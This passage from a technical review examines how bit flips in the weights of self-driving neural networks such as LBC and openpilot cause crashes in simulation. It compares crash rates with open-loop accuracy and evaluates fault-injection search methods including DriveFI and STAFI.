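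Masking by LBC's inactive command branches, which Schmedding and colleagues also mention, explains practically none of the harmless faults in the random campaign. The four branches together have 1,280 weights, or 0.006 percent of the total, so 1,000 random faults would hit a branch 0.06 times on average (own arithmetic). Nearly all the faults were in ResNet-34, which processes every image regardless of the command.

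A fault with no recorded effect can still be harmful, because the record covers only one route and a short list of events. The list doesn't include stopping for no reason or driving too fast on a road with no vehicle ahead.

### The top exponent bit

Some flips are far more dangerous than others, and the number format explains most of the difference. Flipping the exponent bit worth 2^j multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). For the eight exponent bits, these factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4 × 10^9, about 2 × 10^19 and about 3 × 10^38. In an ordinary weight, only flipping the top exponent bit reliably multiplies the value. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a study of bit flips in several kinds of network, proves more generally that the error from fraction bits stays within a fixed limit, while the worst-case error from exponent bits grows doubly exponentially with the number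 of exponent bits. The proof gives an upper limit and doesn't predict the error of any particular weight.

Experiments with image classifiers confirm the role of the top exponent bit. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) examines all single-bit flips in the sign and exponent that reduced a network's accuracy by more than 10 percent. The top exponent bit accounted for about 93 percent of these flips in one small network and 91 percent in another. Most of the rest were in a few lower exponent bits.

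Schmedding and colleagues compared the effects of flipping different bits in LBC's 500 most important weights, in cloudy and rainy weather. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the fraction. The double and triple flips could land anywhere in the weight. This ranking matches how likely each kind of flip is to hit the top exponent bit. The chance is 12.5 percent for a single random flip among the eight exponent bits, 9.4 percent for three random flips in the whole weight, 6.25 percent for two, and zero for a flip in the fraction (own arithmetic).

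The top exponent bit may explain most of the crashes in the random campaign. If a double flip caused a crash whenever it included that bit and never otherwise, LBC would crash in 6.25 percent of runs, which is 62 or 63 crashes in 1,000 runs, give or take about 8. Schmedding and colleagues observed 59, which is consistent with this explanation.

Other results make it doubtful that flips of the top exponent bit cause nearly all the crashes. Hong and colleagues flipped only that bit in 20,000 randomly chosen weights of ResNet50, a larger network from the same family as LBC's image network, and found that 48 percent of these weights were vulnerable. If LBC behaved the same way, flips of the top bit would cause about 30 crashes in 1,000 runs, and other bits would have to cause the remaining 29 or so. The crash rate for the 500 most important weights was 12 percent, but only 6.25 percent of the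 double flips include the top bit, so it can be involved in at most about half of those crashes. The order of the bit positions doesn't settle the question, since it would be the same if every exponent bit were equally dangerous.

The third result comes from openpilot. About 6.25 percent of its 1,000 faults also hit the top exponent bit, yet 21.4 percent of the runs ended in a handover. Flips in other bits must therefore have caused at least seven in ten of the handovers (own arithmetic). Supercombo may be more sensitive to moderate changes because its image network, EfficientNet-B2, uses many small filters that each process a single channel. Such a filter has only a few weights, so an error in one of them is diluted less, but nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

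Schmedding and colleagues chose the weight and the bits for every fault, so they could tabulate the 59 crashes by bit position and by the sign of the weight. That table would show how many crashes involve the top exponent bit and whether corrupting a negative weight is as dangerous as corrupting a positive one, but they did not publish it.

### Where in the network the fault sits

Schmedding and colleagues studied the effect of depth by repeatedly driving four corrupted LBC models, each with a fault in a different layer. Without added protection, the faults in layers 10, 30 and 37 caused a crash in every run, and the fault in layer 38 did so in 84.7 percent of runs.

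A wrong weight in a convolutional layer damages one of the layer's output channels at almost every position in the image. The next layer combines all the channels it receives, so the error can reach all of its outputs. After two or three layers, little of the image information may be intact. This would explain why the fault in layer 30 was as destructive as the one in layer 10, since both are followed by several more layers of ResNet-34. An error in one of the last layers has too few layers after it to spread this way.

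The four percentages measure how reliably four particular faults cause a crash, not the crash rates for the four layers. A typical random fault in layer 10 or 30 probably does nothing, for the reasons given above. The random campaign can't provide a crash rate for each layer, because most of ResNet-34's weights are near the end. The last seven convolutional layers hold 62 percent of LBC's weights and the first ten hold less than 3 percent (own arithmetic), so fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random faults would have hit the first ten.

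The results for layer 38 also show that the fault alone does not decide the outcome. The same wrong weight caused a crash in most runs but not in about 15 percent of them, so a tester who ran only one drive would have about a one in seven chance of classifying the fault as harmless. The car crossed a lane line in only 53.3 percent of the runs, so at least 31 percent of all runs ended in a crash with no recorded crossing (own arithmetic). A monitor that detects only lane crossings would miss these crashes. They are possible because a car can leave the road on its outer side, or hit a wall there, without entering a neighbouring lane.

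Layers 37 and 38 are probably in the command branches, because 36 of LBC's 40 counted layers are in ResNet-34 and the other four are in the branches, one in each. Faults in a branch behave differently from faults in ResNet-34. Yang and colleagues report that branch faults make the car take corners too wide, swerve across lanes or run red lights, as well as crash. Schmedding and colleagues count running a red light as neither a hazard nor an accident, so their crash rate excludes this kind of failure.

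Schmedding and colleagues corrupted a weight in the left-turn branch. At the next left turn, four of the five waypoints were correct and one was clearly wrong. The controller fitted its arc to all five, so the car turned too wide and hit a wall at the side of the road. Only one waypoint was wrong because the network computes each waypoint's heat map in a separate output channel, as Chen and colleagues explain. In a branch with 320 weights, each of the five heat maps has its own 64 (own arithmetic), so a corrupted weight affects only one map.

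The arc is supposed to average out such an error, and a rough calculation shows why it failed here. The calculation is for a gentle bend with evenly spaced waypoints and an arc that starts at the car, in its direction of travel. In a left turn, the car aims at the fourth waypoint's position on the arc. An error in the first waypoint shifts that point sideways by less than 2 percent of the error, but an error in the fifth shifts it by about 41 percent (own arithmetic). If the fifth waypoint is 3 metres too far out, the car aims 1.2 metres too far out. A least-squares fit handles small errors in different directions well, but is much less effective against a single large error at the far end, and a corrupted weight repeats that error in every image until the turn is over.

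### Road, weather and traffic

The 5.9 percent applies to one curved road in cloudy weather. Yang and colleagues found LBC more vulnerable to faults in bad weather such as rain, where it ran more red lights. Sharp bends raised the chance of lane crossings and crashes, and a car that left its lane was more likely to hit someone when pedestrians and other vehicles were around. The slides give no figures for these effects. Schmedding and colleagues later tested a straight road, a curve and a turn at an intersection in cloudy, rainy, sunset and wet conditions, but only with faults in the 500 most important weights. Nobody has published a crash rate for random bit flips in LBC on a second road.

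The shape of the road probably matters a good deal. A damaged network that always steers straight ahead may complete the drive on a straight road but leaves the lane within seconds on a curve. At 30 km/h, a car that goes straight on a bend with a radius of 30 metres is about 1.2 metres off its path after one second and 4.6 metres off after two (own calculation with example values). This fits the hazards that Schmedding and colleagues saw between one and two seconds. Because some faults show up on a curve but not on a straight road, the crash rate on an ordinary mix of roads could be lower than 5.9 percent.

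LBC never saw cloudy weather in training, although Schmedding and colleagues call it ideal. Chen and colleagues trained the agent on clear noon, clear noon after rain, heavy rain at noon and clear sunset. The undamaged agent handled the cloudy curve without a hazard, but its outputs may have a smaller margin for error in unfamiliar weather. A moderate fault could then be enough to push the car out of its lane.

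Traffic can make a fault more likely to cause a crash. A fault that makes the car accelerate is dangerous if the car is already close to a slower vehicle, and one that pulls it to the left is dangerous if it is already near the left lane line. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the same corrupted bits can have drastically different results depending on the driving situation. Some of the faults that seemed harmless on LBC's test road would probably have caused a collision in traffic.

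## Why is a crash rate a stricter test than accuracy?

Accuracy comes from an open-loop test, in which the network processes recorded images and the tester compares each output with the correct one, so an error has no effect on the images that follow. Accuracy is the share of correct outputs or, for a network that plans a path, the average distance between its path and the recorded driver's. Crash rate comes from a closed-loop test, in which the network drives a simulated car and the tester records what happens to the car. A damaged network can score well in the first test and still crash in the second, because rare errors may have little effect on an average, and the average doesn't show when errors occur or how long they last.

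### From wrong frames to a collision

A network that gives a wrong output for 0.1 percent of frames is 99.9 percent accurate. At 20 frames a second, it processes 1,200 frames a minute. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong output in that minute is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent (own arithmetic). Most drives of a few minutes would therefore include an error that barely affects the accuracy score.

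A single wrong frame seldom causes a crash, because the car hardly drifts before the next one arrives. A steering error that pushes the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, about as hard as in a brisk bend, moves it 4 millimetres off its path in one frame (50 milliseconds) and 1.5 metres in a full second. If only one frame is wrong, the next correct output starts to bring the car back. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and the error would have to last about 15 frames to use that up (own arithmetic). If each frame independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, 15 wrong frames in a row practically never happen.

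Accuracy doesn't distinguish between scattered errors and a long run of them. An hour of driving has 72,000 frames, so a network with 99.9 percent accuracy gets 72 of them wrong. These errors may do no harm if they are spread over the hour, but in a row they last 3.6 seconds, long enough for the car to leave the road. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between scattered errors, which make the car weave slightly around its path, and a lasting bias to one side, which inevitably ends in a crash.

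A corrupted weight tends to produce long runs of errors, because it stays wrong in every pass and two images taken 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. Once the car has drifted, the network also has to steer it back from an unfamiliar position. Recorded images don't test this recovery, because they follow the original driver's path whatever the network outputs.

Where an error occurs also matters. Most driving is straight, so most frames in a recording show straight driving. Codevilla and colleagues used real dashboard videos to examine three networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. All three were right in about 90 percent of frames on straight stretches but only 32 to 51 percent of frames in turns, yet their overall accuracy was still 78 to 83 percent. A fault that only affects turns would lower this average very little, but it could make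 the car crash at the first bend.

Finally, accuracy counts mistakes of the same size equally, even when their consequences differ. Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, use a traffic light as an example. Mistaking red for green lowers accuracy exactly as much as mistaking green for red, but the first mistake sends the car into crossing traffic, while the second only makes it stop.

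### How well do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with undamaged networks. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, varying the training data, network depth and training method. A program with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the speed. The team measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive 25 trips in a town and weather it had not seen in training. The correlation between the mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that one number fully predicts the other.

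A network's steering error can be a poor guide to how well it drives. Two of the networks had the same error, 0.0066, but one completed 4 percent of its trips and the other 56 percent. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recorded drives included artificial steering disturbances, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. Both changes add views that a car sees when it is off course. This is good evidence that recovery from errors, which ordinary recordings don't test, explains a large part of the gap.

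If lasting errors do the most harm, a score that adds up errors over successive frames should be a better predictor of driving than one that treats each frame separately. Codevilla and colleagues tried such a score and found no improvement, which counts somewhat against the argument. This is possibly because the car in a recording never drifts, so adding up errors along its path still leaves out the feedback. The team also excluded the worse half of the networks before computing the correlations, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is across the full range.

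*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving networks that other researchers had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the completed share of a route by penalties for collisions, red lights and very slow driving. The open-loop measure was the average distance from the recorded path, which had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven networks. Recomputing it from the published table gives −0.14 (own arithmetic). With so few networks, neither value is distinguishable from no correlation. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better.

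NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, checks a planned four-second path for collisions, leaving the road and sufficient progress, instead of only measuring its distance from the recorded path. For eight networks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and the driving score, but only 0.45 between its collision score and the driving score. The driving score is not a crash rate, so the lower correlation doesn't show that the collision score predicts crashes poorly. SafeDrive, the network with the best collision score, came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to slow, cautious driving. The collision scores were also all between 97.8 and 99.5 percent, so there was little difference between the networks to rank them by.

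*iPad* (2025) reports a similar comparison of 20 versions of its driving network, saved at different stages of training. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in the closed loop. The suggested cause is that recorded vehicles follow their old paths whatever the tested car does, whereas real drivers react.

In a 2024 study that Wang and colleagues cite, a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a widely used data set using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any images. A network could therefore score well while making little use of its cameras, and its score may not drop when a fault corrupts the weights that process images.

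Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures among networks that share one design, but not across different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes scores like NAVSIM's as "proxy evidence" and recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

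These studies compare working networks whose errors differ modestly. A hardware fault can change a network's errors far more, and a network that outputs nonsense fails any test. Open-loop scores should therefore be better at separating harmful faults from harmless ones than at ranking good networks. Studies that measure both open-loop scores and crash rates for the same faults can test this.

### The same faults, measured twice

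Designers of accelerators, which are chips built for neural-network arithmetic, usually judge a fault by the error it causes in the network's output. They may learn how it affects a car only after the chip has been made. To help them, Huang and Liu put a simulated chip with faults into the CARLA loop. A detailed simulation of the chip was at least a hundred times slower than running the network on a graphics processor, and the experiment did not finish within a week. So for their measurements, they used software to flip bits in the network's inputs, weights and activations.

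The agent used ResNet-34, like LBC, but produced steering, throttle and brake values directly. It drove 100 missions in normal traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. Huang and Liu measured the same bit error rates in two ways:

- **At the network's output:** the share of outputs that differed from the fault-free run by more than 0.01, and the average size of the difference.
- **On the road:** the share of missions completed without a collision, the completed part of the route, and the distance driven before the mission ended.

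As the bit error rate rose, the output measures worsened gradually, while the driving measures changed much more. At low rates the output measures were almost the same in all 100 missions, so a designer who looked only at them would have missed that the driving results varied widely and that random faults still made missions fail.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Huang and Liu show it in a graph without stating values. With 100 missions, a success rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points (own arithmetic). Part of the contrast arises because a mission either succeeds or fails, so its results vary more than an average over thousands of outputs. Success or failure is a fair way to describe driving, but the wider spread alone doesn't prove that the output measures miss something.

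Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*. Their network, YOLOP, finds lane lines, drivable road and other vehicles in camera images, and a separate controller steers towards the centre of the lane. Their two-step method, TIARA, starts with an open-loop test. They flipped the most significant bit of each of 7.94 million weights, one weight at a time, and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved on three still images per scenario. In the second step, they let the car drive for 23 seconds with each of the 1,000 faults that caused the largest errors in that scenario (the worst 0.013 percent).

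The nine scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a straight road with another vehicle changing lanes, each in daylight, at night and in rain. The table shows how often the steering wheel turned at least 1.5 times as far as in the fault-free drive, and how many runs ended with the car leaving its lane.

| Conditions | Strong steering, straight road | Strong steering, winding road | Strong steering, other vehicle changing lanes | Lane departures |
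|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 2 |
| Night | 0.9% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 3 |
| Rain | 3.8% | 2.3% | 35.1% | 9 |

Hegde and colleagues conclude that the controller masked 99.1 to 99.8 percent of the faults. That matches the counts only if there were 1,000 runs for each kind of weather. If the counts cover all three roads, and therefore 3,000 runs, the car left its lane in 0.07 to 0.3 percent of them (own arithmetic). Either way, the car stayed in its lane with nearly all of the faults that looked worst on still images.

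In one recorded drive, a fault caused a large error in the estimated lane centre after 6.75 seconds. The controller steered at 45 times the normal angle, and the car's deviation peaked 2.4 seconds later at about 15 times its normal value. The controller kept correcting and brought the car most of the way back. The wrong estimates would count as errors in an accuracy test, but the drive would not count as a crash.

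The test set-up partly explains the high masking rate. The car in the lane-centring test drove at 12 km/h, which gives a controller plenty of time to correct errors, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. The choice of bit may also matter, because the most significant bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight is the sign bit, which is far less dangerous to flip than the top exponent bit.

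The open-loop step was good at identifying harmless faults. Hegde and colleagues drove with 200 faults that had changed the estimates slightly and 200 that had not changed them at all. In daylight, the steering wheel never turned by more than 1.4 radians, compared with 1.2 in the fault-free drive on the winding road. With 200 faults from the high-impact group, it turned by up to 9.4 radians, or one and a half turns. In an emergency lane-keeping system at 60 km/h, two high-impact faults let the car drift out of its lane, while no low-impact fault did. Ten of the faults gave matching lane departures when the network ran on a real embedded computer connected to the simulator. A sample of 200 could still miss a dangerous kind of fault that makes up less than about 1.5 percent of its group (own arithmetic).

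Still images were much less useful for judging how bad a fault is. On the straight road, no fault moved the estimated lane centre in these images by more than 4.1 centimetres. But during drives on that road, some faults turned the steering wheel by 8 radians, compared with 0.4 without a fault. The controller steers according to the error in the estimate, so the estimate must have been wrong by far more than 4 centimetres during those drives. The three images did not include the views that made these faults dangerous. The location of the worst faults also differed between the two steps. The open-loop test found sensitive layers near both the network's input and its output, but in the closed loop the controller masked most of the faults near the input.

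An open-loop test therefore works best as a filter. Hegde and colleagues' test took about one second of computing per fault, compared with 13 seconds for a drive. Testing every fault by driving would have taken roughly 40 times as long as their open-loop tests and drives together. But the filter has to select faults that are likely to cause crashes. Zhao and colleagues found that corrupting the weights that matter most for openpilot's accuracy caused few or no crashes.

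### When a crash rate is the more lenient test

A crash rate ignores every error that doesn't end in a collision. This matters most for openpilot. In the random campaign by Schmedding and colleagues, faults raised the share of runs with a lane crossing from 10 to 23.4 percent, while only 0.1 percent ended in a crash. Someone who saw only the crash rate might conclude that random faults hardly affect openpilot. In LBC, every hazard became a crash, so counting hazards separately adds no information.

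On a quiet road, the crash rate leaves out most lane crossings that would cause a collision in traffic, while a count of lane crossings includes them.

A car can also achieve a low crash rate by not driving. A fault that makes the network brake for no reason and stay stopped causes no collision in an empty simulation, but would be dangerous on a motorway. For this reason, Huang and Liu count a mission as a success only if the car also reaches its destination. Codevilla and colleagues found that even closed-loop measures agree only partly with each other, with a correlation of 0.44 between the average distance covered and the number of kilometres between violations. They advise reporting several measures.

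The crash rate is stricter than accuracy in one sense, because correct frames cannot make up for an error that causes a crash. If a network is wrong in 20 of the 1,200 frames of a one-minute drive and those errors steer the car into a wall, its accuracy is 98.3 percent, but the drive still counts as a crash. For errors that the car survives, accuracy is the stricter measure, because it counts every one of them. A network can therefore pass either test and fail the other. The crash rate is more relevant to safety, provided that the roads and traffic give a fault a chance to cause harm.

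Hazards and near misses, in which the car comes close to a collision without touching anything, fill part of the gap. They are also more frequent than crashes, so an experiment can measure them with fewer runs. If a new defence halved openpilot's crash rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, researchers would need about 47,000 runs with the defence and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a drop in the hazard rate from 2.6 to 1.3 percent would take about 1,800 runs each (own arithmetic). The 1,000 runs common in this field are too few to reliably detect such a small change in openpilot's crash rate.

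Frequent events are not necessarily better indicators of danger than rare ones. In Hegde and colleagues' tests, strong steering was most common at night with another vehicle changing lanes, but the car left its lane most often in rain. A defence could also reduce mild disturbances without reducing the rare fatal ones. Researchers can guard against this by publishing, for every run, the smallest distance to another vehicle, the largest deviation from the lane, any handover to the driver and whether the car reached its destination. Readers could then set their own thresholds for a hazard and check whether the runs with the closest calls are also the most likely to end in a crash.

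## How bad are the most damaging faults, and how are they found?

The most damaging faults cause a crash in nearly every drive. In LBC, Schmedding and colleagues tested four corrupted weights over repeated runs, and three of them caused a crash every time. For openpilot, Zhao and colleagues searched for pairs of bit flips that distort the planned path as much as possible, and reported a crash in 85.5 percent of drives. They withdrew their paper on 20 April 2026, stating that inconsistencies in the fault-injection protocol and timing analysis "may lead to incorrect conclusions". No corrected version seems to have appeared. The withdrawal affects all of their results, including the random baseline with sign flips, so their figures are unconfirmed.

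### Why random sampling misses rare faults

If a share *q* of all faults is dangerous, the chance that *n* random injections hit at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n

An experimenter who injects faults at random needs about 3/q injections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous fault, where q is the fraction of faults that are dangerous. If one fault in a million is dangerous, that means three million drives, or 5.7 years of simulation at one minute per drive (own arithmetic).

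In openpilot, 1,000 random faults produced only one crash, which is too few to learn what dangerous faults have in common. In LBC, random injection caused a crash in 5.9 percent of runs, which corresponds to roughly 620 million dangerous double flips (own arithmetic), so a tester finds plenty of them by chance.

The harm a fault does also depends on when it occurs. A fault lasting one camera frame may be harmless on an open road but fatal just after another car has cut in. A guided search can therefore look for a dangerous place in the software, a dangerous moment in the drive, or both.

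### DriveFI looks for the dangerous moment

DriveFI, the tool that *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* introduced, predicts which faults will make a safe situation unsafe before it simulates any of them. It measures safety as a distance:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here *d_safe* is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d_stop* is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as δ is positive, both ahead and to the side. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

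DriveFI predicts δ with a Bayesian network, a model that links variables such as throttle, speed and steering angle through probabilities. The network covers three successive time steps and was trained on simulated drives with and without random faults. For each camera frame of a fault-free drive, DriveFI sets one variable to a wrong value, estimates the car's next speed and direction, and calculates the new stopping distance from the equations of motion. The simulator then runs only the faults that this calculation marks as critical.

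In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a motorway when another car cuts in, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and even maximum braking can't prevent the collision. If the fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the car would have had 20 metres in which to recover.

The developers applied the search to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in three urban scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 frames with 41 possible types of fault per frame, or 98,400 possible faults. The search selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them (82 percent) led to a hazard in the simulator. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, mostly when a pedestrian had just come into view, when the car was starting to brake, or in turns without a vehicle ahead to follow. The search found no critical fault in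 the scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane.

The developers calculate a speed-up of 3,690 times by comparing four hours with the 615 days they would need to simulate every fault. This leaves out the roughly 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults. With those hours included, the speed-up is about 250 times for one scenario, or about 760 if the four hours covered all three scenarios (own arithmetic). Neither figure includes the time spent collecting training data.

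Random injection found no hazards in 5,000 experiments, but comparing it with the search also partly means comparing different faults. At least 2,400 of the experiments flipped bits in processor results on Nvidia's driving system, while the search set Apollo's software variables to extreme values. The 460 confirmed hazards are about one in 640 of the faults on the search's list, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have included about eight (own arithmetic). It is fairer to say that a fault picked by the search was about 500 times as likely to be hazardous as one drawn at random from the list, or less if the search missed many hazards.

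Many of the accidents the paper reports look like near misses. It describes 95 percent of its hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian, but it counts any approach to within 1 metre as a hazard, and the median closest distance was 0.32 metres.

DriveFI didn't corrupt weights. Its developers assumed that ECC protects memory, and in the guided search each fault lasted for one frame, about 0.13 seconds. A corrupted weight stays wrong, so it can cause harm in any dangerous situation that comes up later. With both kinds of fault, the driving situation has a large influence on the outcome.

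Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, tested a driving system on an embedded computer connected to the CARLA simulator. When 10 percent of camera frames went missing, the car still completed 94 percent of its drives behind another vehicle and 89 percent of its sharp turns, but only 55 percent of its overtaking manoeuvres. FaultGene uses a language model to write such test scenarios, but a person still specifies the type, timing and severity of each fault. It therefore saves work in preparing tests but does not search for the worst fault.

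### Ranking weights by their importance

Schmedding and colleagues searched for dangerous places in the network. Their method, Taylor-guided fault injection, gives each weight an importance score:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in the weight. Removing a weight changes it by its own value, so gradient times weight estimates the resulting change in the error, and the score is the square of that product. For example, a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores only 0.0001, because the error is much more sensitive to the smaller weight. Researchers originally used this score for pruning.

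Schmedding and colleagues calculated the gradients on recordings of real driving, ranked all the weights, and injected double flips into the top 500 and the top 50. The most important weights were concentrated in the early layers of both networks. Random injection rarely reaches these layers in LBC because they hold few of its weights.

| Share of runs with this event | Random weights | Top 500 | Top 50 |
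|---|---|---|---|
| LBC: crash | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |
| openpilot: car crosses a lane line | 23.4% | 29.6% | 62.5% |
| openpilot: car follows too closely (H1) | 2.0% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| openpilot: car leaves its lane (H2) | 0.6% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| openpilot: crash (A1 or A2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| openpilot: control returns to the driver | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

The ranking clearly helps in LBC, but only by a factor of about two. If each weight was tested once, the 95 percent interval for the top 500 is 9 to 15 percent, well above the random rate. For the top 50 it is 7 to 26 percent, so the rise from 12 percent in the top 500 to 14 percent in the top 50 may be chance (own arithmetic). The ranking might work better with images from CARLA, because LBC learned to drive entirely in simulation and the weights that matter for real footage aren't necessarily the ones that matter on a simulated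 road.

In openpilot, the ranking had a far larger effect on hazards than on crashes. Lane departures were 27 times as frequent as with random faults, while the crash rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The results are given in steps of 0.1 percent, which suggests about 1,000 runs for the top 50 weights, or about 20 per weight. Crashes would then have risen from one to about five, too small a difference to rule out chance (own arithmetic).

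The top-ranked faults were also harder for openpilot to detect. Its most common alert, for a path that the controller can't follow, appeared in 19.8 percent of runs with random faults but only 4.0 percent of runs with faults in the top 50 weights. The damaged network evidently produced wrong paths that the controller could still follow. Schmedding and colleagues conclude that their method finds rarer faults that challenge the safety checks more. Their alert counts are incomplete, though. For the top 50, the three recorded alert types add up to 8.3 percent of runs, while control returned to the driver in 18.3 percent.

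### STAFI searches for both place and moment

Zhao and colleagues' method, STAFI (spatiotemporal-aware fault injection), uses the same importance score only to shortlist 100 weights. It then scores individual bits in these weights by how far a flip moves the network's predictions in a chosen direction, such as towards stronger acceleration or a left turn. The importance score treats errors in opposite directions alike because it squares the result. Most of the flips that STAFI selected were in exponent and sign bits.

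The timing part of the method waits for a driving situation in which the intended error is dangerous. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, had applied this idea to faulty sensor data in an early version of openpilot, using triggers derived from a hazard analysis. For instance, unwanted acceleration is dangerous when the car is faster than the vehicle ahead and less than two to three seconds behind it. Faults triggered by such rules covered more hazards than faults triggered at random times.

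STAFI's main experiment combined four driving scenarios with five types of fault and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. The results, all from the withdrawn paper, were as follows:

| Intended error | Follows too closely (H1) | Leaves lane (H2) | Hits vehicle ahead (A1) | Side collision (A2) | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
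| Steering left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
| Steering right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
| Acceleration and left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Acceleration and right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |
| All 400 runs | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% | 3.64 s |

Steering faults caused hazards the fastest and were among the most destructive. When a fault steered the car to the right, the first hazard came after 1.32 seconds on average. A car at 35 mph travels about 21 metres in that time. Faults that only made the car accelerate caused fewer crashes, possibly because a car that speeds up in its own lane has to close a gap before it hits anything.

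Surprisingly, a fault that combined acceleration with steering to the left took 6.95 seconds to cause a hazard, longer than either error took alone. The search may have chosen different, weaker bits for the combined goal. The problems with the timing analysis that led to the withdrawal may also explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, in two of the scenarios. The car hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5 percent of runs and had no side collisions. With 11 crashes in 40 runs, the true rate for these faults could be from about 16 to 43 percent, even if all the runs were independent (own arithmetic). The search targeted only acceleration, and acceleration faults caused no side collisions in the old version either, so the result isn't evidence that the new version steers more safely under faults.

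### Do STAFI's claims hold up?

The abstract credits STAFI with finding 29.56 times as many hazard-inducing faults as the strongest baseline. This number is a ratio of hazard rates, not of faults found:

(42.25 + 76) / (3 + 1) = 29.56

The numerator exceeds 100 percent because it adds the rates of the two hazards, which counts runs with both hazards twice. The share of runs with at least one hazard must be between 76 and 100 percent for STAFI and between 3 and 4 percent for the baseline. The ratio of these shares is therefore between 19 and 33 (own arithmetic).

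A more serious problem is that the baselines flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could also flip exponent bits. So part of STAFI's advantage comes from the more harmful type of flip, not from the search. A fair test would apply the same exponent flips to randomly chosen weights.

In the random campaign by Schmedding and colleagues, about 62 of the 1,000 double flips in openpilot would have included the top exponent bit, yet only one run ended in a crash. This suggests that the choice of weight matters and that exponent flips alone would not produce a crash rate of 85.5 percent. The comparison is loose because openpilot handed control back to the driver in many of those runs.

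The benefit of timing the fault is uncertain too. When STAFI selected the bits but the fault started at a random time, Zhao and colleagues recorded a crash in 80.5 percent of runs, compared with 85.5 percent when the driving situation triggered the fault. Even with 400 independent runs in each group, a difference of 5 points is just within the range of chance (own arithmetic). It is plausible that the benefit is small, because a persistent fault that starts at a harmless moment is still present when a dangerous one arrives. Triggering the fault by driving situation mainly made hazards happen sooner, reducing the average time to a hazard from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds.

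The result is also less precise than 400 runs would suggest. The runs cover 20 combinations of scenario and fault type, and the repeats reuse a few selected faults, so the 85.5 percent applies only to those faults.

Finally, ordinary ECC may stop the faults, because it corrects two flips in different memory words. STAFI selects its two bits from a list of 100 weights. Bits in different weights share a 64-bit word only if the weights are adjacent in memory. Two weights picked independently from Supercombo's 5.8 million have about a one in 5.8 million chance of sharing a word (own arithmetic). Unless the selected pairs share a word, the reported crash rate applies only to computers without working ECC.

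### Why the importance ranking did less in 2026

Corrupting the weights with the highest importance scores caused many more hazards in Schmedding and colleagues' 2024 experiments, but almost none when Zhao and colleagues used the ranking as a baseline in 2026. The type of flip most likely explains the difference. Schmedding and colleagues flipped two random bits of a weight, which often changed its exponent, while Zhao and colleagues' baseline reversed only the sign.

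In principle, the importance score should suit sign flips well, because reversing a weight's sign changes it by twice as much as removing it, so the ranking is the same for both. The score is much less suited to a flip that multiplies a weight by 2^128, because a gradient describes only small changes. Sign flips in the top-ranked weights still had so little effect that openpilot can apparently lose almost any one or two weights without trouble. The harm in 2024 probably came from large exponent changes in sensitive parts of the network.

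The faults also had different amounts of time to take effect. In the 2024 runs, the faults were present from the first image. Hazards from the top-ranked weights began only after 15 seconds and increased towards the 50th second. In the 2026 runs with random timing, the fault began 20 to 40 seconds into a 60-second drive, so a slowly developing hazard may not have had time to appear.

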